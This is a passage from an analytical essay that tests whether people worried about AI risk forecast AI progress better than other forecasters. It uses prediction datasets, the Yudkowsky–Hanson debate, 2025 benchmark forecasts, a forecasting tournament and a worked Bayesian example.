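The exclusive version of the claim fails if even one person expected rapid progress long before it was obvious, had roughly the right reason, and was not raising an alarm. Moravec is an awkward counterexample because a defender could say that he saw the danger and did not mind it. Kurzweil is a better one, although he wrote a long chapter on the dangers of technology. Sutton, the clearest counterexample, was probably already giving even odds of human-level AI by 2040 some months before Matthews left the conference thinking that AI was a distraction.

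By some definitions, human-level AI has not arrived, so a strict judge could say that Sutton's dates are still open. But the claim is about rapid progress, which has happened, and the same strict standard would also deny the risk thinkers credit. The version of the claim that credits only the risk thinkers with foresight is false, though it is an easy mistake to make when praising them.

### Lucky guesses

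People have been predicting AI for more than seventy years, and some of them were bound to be right. A defender of the risk thinkers can therefore say that Moravec and Kurzweil are just the lucky ones people remember.

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala 2012) gives some idea of how many people were making predictions about AI. It draws on 257 predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, taking the middle of any range. Fifteen of those years had already passed, most of them in predictions from before the funding slump of the 1980s and 1990s. Thirty-four of the 95 predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joke that researchers expect AI just in time to save them from dying. In the 55 cases where they could estimate the predictor's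 lifespan, only 12 of the dates fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

People often predict that AI is "about twenty years" away, and comparing forecasts with this habit helps to separate luck from insight. Someone who gave that answer between 2004 and 2013 would have named a year between 2020 and 2038, which now looks sensible but took no knowledge of AI. Schmidhuber's 2006 forecast of 25 years and Yudkowsky's 1999 forecast of 21 years both fit the habit. It does not explain Kurzweil's 1999 forecast of thirty years or Moravec's 1988 forecast of humanlike robots in fifty years.

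A fairer test is to choose forecasters by their method before checking their results. Vinge, Bostrom, Kurzweil, Schmidhuber and Moravec all worked from the speed or price of computers, and their dates for machines that rival or surpass people run from about 2023 to 2040. Someone who trusted everyone using this method in 2006 would have been well ahead of the machine-learning researchers of 2016, whose median answer was 2061. Two of the five, Vinge and Bostrom, also count as risk thinkers, so the method explains the group's foresight at least as well as concern about AI risk does.

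Nobody has collected every forecast of this kind, though, and some failed, including Moravec's from 1976. Armstrong and Sotala add that an argument from Moore's law to AI works only if the forecaster has shown that AI needs no new insights, a step many forecasters in their collection skipped.

### A spreadsheet error

The best-known result in Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 paper was that experts' predicted dates for AI looked just like everybody else's. If that were true, knowing about AI would not help anyone predict when it will arrive, and there would be little point in arguing over which group had more foresight. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) repeated the result.

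The error in Armstrong and Sotala (2012) came from a misread column. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the public spreadsheet records how each predictor arrived at the date, but not whether the predictor was an expert. One of the eight possible entries for the method is "expert authority", which seems to cover both experts who relied on intuition and non-experts who relied on experts. Sixty-two predictions have this entry, exactly the number of experts in the paper. So the paper counted AI researchers as experts only when they gave no argument for their dates. Moravec, Kurzweil, Schmidhuber, Brooks and Good all appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake.

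Grace did not have time to sort the predictors properly, but Armstrong supplied a breakdown by field:

| Predictors | Said 10–25 years | Said more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

Armstrong warned that the data are very sparse, but people who had chosen to think about human-level AI, as researchers or as futurists, expected it much sooner than ordinary AI researchers did. Moravec, Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and Bostrom all belong to the first group. Early forecasts were therefore common in that group, whether or not the forecaster was worried.

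The collection cannot settle the comparative version of the claim, because it also does not record who was worried about AI risk. Adding that information would take a few days of reading and would help resolve this dispute more than another list of famous successes.

### Careers and institutions

Matthews has two arguments that do not depend on dates. One is that the people he met in 2015 staked their careers on their belief. Chris Olah more or less founded the study of what happens inside neural networks and went on to co-found Anthropic. Amanda Askell shaped the personality of Anthropic's model Claude, and Buck Shlegeris founded the safety group Redwood Research. By contrast, most people who admired Kurzweil's graphs in 1999 did not act on them.

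Staking a career on a belief shows more clearly than words that someone holds it seriously, though the belief may still be mistaken. Such commitment does not separate risk thinkers from the outside forecasters in this history. Hinton, Schmidhuber and Sutton spent decades on learning methods while the methods were unfashionable. Moravec spent his career on robots that were too slow because they lacked computing power. Kurzweil bet money on his forecast date.

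His other argument in 2015 was that if AI were such a big deal, computer scientists would be issuing joint statements about its dangers, as climate scientists do about climate change, and insurers would be preparing for the shock. Neither was happening, and he took that as evidence that AI wasn't such a big deal. He now thinks these institutions are worse at prediction than he had assumed, or have less reason to try. He also admits to a bias, which he thinks academics share, against anything that sounded like futurism.

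This is the best support for the comparative version. Surveys of machine-learning researchers also support it, since the median forecast date for AI that could do every task did not change until after ChatGPT. An older case shows that standing in a field is a poor guide to who understands its future. Armstrong and colleagues compared the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, in which the founders of AI set out their plans, with the criticisms of the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. The founders had the expertise and could reasonably have been expected to be more reliable, but Dreyfus turned out to be far more accurate.

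However, it was not hard to forecast better than institutions, and the outside forecasters did so too. The risk thinkers did much better than the average computer scientist of 2015, but about as well as people who had followed the price of computing for decades. Legg largely took his forecast date from Kurzweil, and Cotra's was later than Sutton's.

### What risk thinkers got wrong

If hindsight makes Moravec look better than he should, it can do the same for the risk thinkers. Matthews partly concedes this when he cites the Extropians as a case of speculation about the future going badly wrong. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both argued on the Extropians' mailing list in the 1990s, so the community Matthews now trusts partly grew out of one whose record he considers poor. The people who kept their interest in AI look better today than those who stayed with other technologies.

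Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, thought newcomers were deferring too much to Yudkowsky, who had begun to write as though catastrophe were nearly certain. Garfinkel was worried about AI himself, and put the chance of it causing an existential catastrophe this century at a low-to-middle single-digit percentage. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) lists predictions that Yudkowsky had made with great confidence.

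In 1999, aged about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010" and would by default destroy humanity. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed people, probably around 2008 or 2010. His institute also began work on a programming language for building it, promising a quantum leap in the documentation. Later he imagined a few programmers in a basement using deep insights and little computing power to write an AI that would rewrite itself and soon outclass everyone. Garfinkel thinks the following decade, in which compute and data contributed so much to progress, is strong evidence against this picture.

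He says that he cherry-picked the examples and that a full survey would be kinder to Yudkowsky. He defends this choice by saying that many readers already knew about Yudkowsky's successes. That is reasonable as a correction, but readers can't tell from his list how often Yudkowsky was right.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* avoids most of that problem by taking one long document and scoring what is in it. "Foom" was the debaters' word for an AI that improves itself to superhuman level within weeks or hours. Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about it between 2008 and 2013, and made a number of smaller predictions along the way. These are the ones that the essay treats as fairly easy to judge:

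| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a vast hand-written database of facts, a promising route to AI? | no | yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, AI or a computer copy of a scanned brain? | AI | the copy, by a little | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI systems easily share what they have learned? | no | yes, once designs converge | Hanson |
| Will an improvement to one AI project help the others? | not much | yes | Hanson |
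| What matters most for progress? | better algorithms | computing power and accumulated knowledge | Hanson |

The essay concludes that Hanson did a little better overall, but allows that a reader who weights the topics differently could call the result a draw or an easy win for Hanson. The list is short, and its author admits to skimming parts of a 700-page text. Hanson was also badly wrong to expect serious AI projects to borrow from Cyc.

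Yudkowsky thought that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even one from 1996, could run a mind about as intelligent as a person's. A personal computer from 1997 had roughly a millionth of the computing power Moravec thought necessary. In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky brought up Moravec's and Kurzweil's reasoning more than once to reject it. Hanson, who did not share his fear of a sudden takeover, said that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to "implement old methods more vigorously", which describes the following decade well.

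Yudkowsky also underestimated the neural networks behind recent progress. In 2023 he told Lex Fridman that he had not expected stacking more layers of transformers to lead all the way to general AI, and that GPT-4 had already gone further than he thought the approach would. He was early and right in saying that AI would matter enormously this century, but wrong about what would drive it. Other risk thinkers, such as Legg, Shulman and Gwern, did believe that compute would drive it. Anyone counting the whole community's correct forecasts would have to decide whether to credit someone who was right about AI's importance but wrong about the mechanism.

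Ngo, whose essay on deep learning makes a version of the uniqueness claim, answered Garfinkel in the comments. He thought Yudkowsky was one of the best few thinkers in the world on a very difficult topic. He argued that most people have no embarrassing predictions because they never made any large claims, and that "a mixed track record is the price of entry". This is a fair defence of Yudkowsky, but anyone who accepts it must also excuse the misses of Kurzweil, whose predictions for 2019 were mostly marked false by Armstrong's volunteers, and of Moravec, who got the 1980s wrong.

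### Forecasts for 2025

Matthews puts weight on recent short-range forecasts. Epoch AI analysed a survey of such forecasts, in which 421 people predicted what AI would do in 2025. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. They were therefore a good sample of the people Matthews has in mind.

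| What they predicted for the end of 2025 | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer-security puzzles | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
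| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts of test scores were good, and two were almost exact. The forecasters did less well on the world outside the tests. They predicted only half of the actual revenue, and they expected the public to become far more concerned than it did. Although the group was worried about AI, it gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of how much its models could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, and OpenAI did raise it.

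Cotra came third in the contest and Wildeford fourteenth, which supports Matthews's opinion of them. But nearly all the contestants came from the same community, so these ranks show that the two are good forecasters among people worried about AI. Testing whether worried people forecast better than others would require unworried contestants too, and Epoch AI did not break the scores down by how worried contestants were.

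On the benchmark questions, people who expected machines that could do everything by 2030 scored −0.014 on average, and people who expected them later scored +0.059. Higher is better, and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2, so a gap that small could easily be chance (p = 0.39). People can agree about next year's test scores and disagree by decades about what follows, because they disagree about what the tests measure. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who expects the change to take decades, disagree in this way. Accuracy about 2025 is therefore weak evidence for which of two long-range forecasters to believe.

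### Accuracy and fear of extinction

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. Some were experts on particular threats to humanity, and others were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on short-range questions. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares each participant's accuracy on those questions with their beliefs about long-term risks, including extinction. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

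This is the most direct evidence on the evidential version, and it counts against it. But most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI, so the scores partly measure how well people guessed the price of hydrogen. On AI alone the groups did differ. The institute took four AI results and reported the probability that each group had given to what actually happened:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
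|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups were surprised, but the superforecasters gave the outcomes well under half the probability that the experts did. The experts had also been much more worried about AI causing extinction. The more worried group forecast better on these four questions, as the comparative version of the claim predicts.

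The climate questions suggest another explanation, that experts on both AI and climate expected the technology they knew to advance quickly. The climate experts forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters forecast $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters about AI and less accurate about climate, and the two groups did equally well overall.

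Yudkowsky expected both nanotechnology and AI to transform the world soon, and Kurzweil expected rapid progress in AI and in carbon-nanotube chips. People who expect most technologies to move fast will be right about the ones that do, and in 2026 most of the attention is on AI. Their success in forecasting AI may therefore be less impressive than it looks, whether or not they were worried about its risks.

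The tournament also gives some support to forecasting by extending trends, as Moravec did. Over three years, individual participants, including experts and superforecasters, did not beat a simple rule that continued each existing trend, though the rule did well partly because many of the questions concerned things that change slowly.

### What foresight implies about danger

Even if risk thinkers had foreseen progress more often than anyone else, that would not prove they are right about danger. The evidential version of the claim holds only if people who foresee progress are also more likely to be right about danger. The numbers that follow are invented and only show how the inference works.

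Take 1,000 people with opinions about AI, and suppose that 100 of them judge its dangers reliably. Nobody knows which ones. Half of the reliable people, 50, foresaw the progress. If only 5% of the other 900 did, that adds 45 people:

50 ÷ (50 + 45) ≈ 53%

Somebody who picks a person at random from those who foresaw the progress now has a 53% chance of finding a reliable judge of danger, up from 10%. If 30% of the others foresaw it, however, that adds 270 people:

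50 ÷ (50 + 270) ≈ 16%

A risk thinker's foresight about AI progress is strong evidence of good judgement about danger if few people with poor judgement about danger also foresaw that progress, and weak evidence if many did.

The outside forecasters bear on this in two ways. By the risk thinkers' own lights, Kurzweil is a man who foresaw the progress and misjudged the danger, so each case like his raises the share of others who foresaw it. He is also a rival with the same credential. Suppose that a risk thinker and an optimist contradict each other about danger, so that at most one of them is reliable, and that each had a 10% chance of being reliable before anyone looked at their records. If both foresaw the progress and 5% of unreliable people do, the cases compare like this:

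only the risk thinker is reliable: 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.00225

only the optimist is reliable: 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.00225

neither is: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.00203

The risk thinker's chance is the top figure divided by the sum of all three, or about 34%, and the optimist's is the same. Foresight has made both of them more credible, but it is no reason to favor one over the other.

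| Share of unreliable people who foresaw progress | Chance that a risk thinker who foresaw it is reliable | The same, if an optimist foresaw it too |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 53% | 34% |
| 10% | 36% | 26% |
| 30% | 16% | 14% |
| 50% | 10% | 9% |

The right row depends on who the other people are. Among all computer scientists in 2010, 5% might even be too high. But someone deciding whom to believe about the dangers of AI is usually choosing among people who have thought hard about advanced AI, and early dates were common among them. In Armstrong's breakdown, about half of the futurists and half of the researchers on general AI expected it within 10 to 25 years. Anyone who read Kurzweil in 1999 and believed him also had a good date for human-level AI, even if their judgement about other things was poor. For a comparison with people who have thought hard about advanced AI, the 30% row seems more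 realistic than the 5% row.

The assumption that half of the reliable people foresaw the progress may also be wrong. A careful person might think hard about the dangers and refuse to guess when the technology will come. If only 20% of the reliable people foresaw the progress, compared with 30% of the others, then learning that someone foresaw it would lower the chance that they are reliable from 10% to about 7%.

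A defender can still argue that predicting AI progress and recognizing its dangers are linked. Matthews thinks the people he met in 2015 were united by openness to a strange idea. Such openness might help people recognize dangers as well as predict timing. Hinton and Bengio became publicly alarmed at about the time they shortened their timelines, which suggests that taking fast progress seriously leads some people to take the danger seriously. But openness also leads people to accept bad ideas, as the nanotechnology forecast shows, and Sutton and Kurzweil believed in fast progress without becoming alarmed.

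The outside forecasters do not all support the view that AI is safe, either. Moravec's foresight gives some support to the risk thinkers' prediction that machines will displace humanity, though he did not share their dismay. Kurzweil's foresight counts against that prediction. This arithmetic helps assess how much to trust a person, but it does not give the probability that AI is dangerous, and an argument about danger can be sound even if the person who makes it has no record of forecasting.

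### Directions and numbers

Ngo and Garfinkel ended up disagreeing about what trust is for. Ngo thinks trust is mainly useful for deciding which of the many ideas to take seriously, and that Yudkowsky has earned a lot of it. He accepts that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, and would correct for that. Garfinkel agrees that Yudkowsky is unusually original but says that originality and accuracy are separate questions. By 2022 the people he was writing for already took AI risk seriously. They needed to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon was 5% or 99%, and recognizing the risk early does not make someone good at estimating that chance.

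In the same discussion, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave an example of why the number matters. Suppose a donor wants to prevent a pandemic that would wipe out humanity. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone anyway, the work matters in only one world in 10,000, so its value falls by a factor of 10,000. If the chance is below 50%, its value falls by less than half. Ngo replied that donors should divide their money among a few coherent views of the world instead of adopting anybody's probabilities, and that the division would not depend much on whether Yudkowsky says 90% or 45%. Shah thought that the shares would then matter a great deal. He was right, and a forecaster's record would be one obvious way to set them.

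On this reading, Matthews's new rule is sensible so long as it means listening to someone and not simply believing him. A 16% chance that he is a reliable judge of a danger to everyone is enough reason to hear him out, but not to adopt his estimate.

Ngo also imagined a version of Kurzweil who predicts that compute will drive AI but believes that individuals are powerless to change the future. Ngo wrote that this person would deserve credit for his forecast but very little say in what to do, since he might have no idea which policies make a difference. The same caution applies to risk thinkers. Garfinkel notes in his essay that Yudkowsky's institute, which now wants the world to stop building superintelligence, started out trying to build it as fast as it could, because Yudkowsky thought nothing else would save humanity from nanotechnology.
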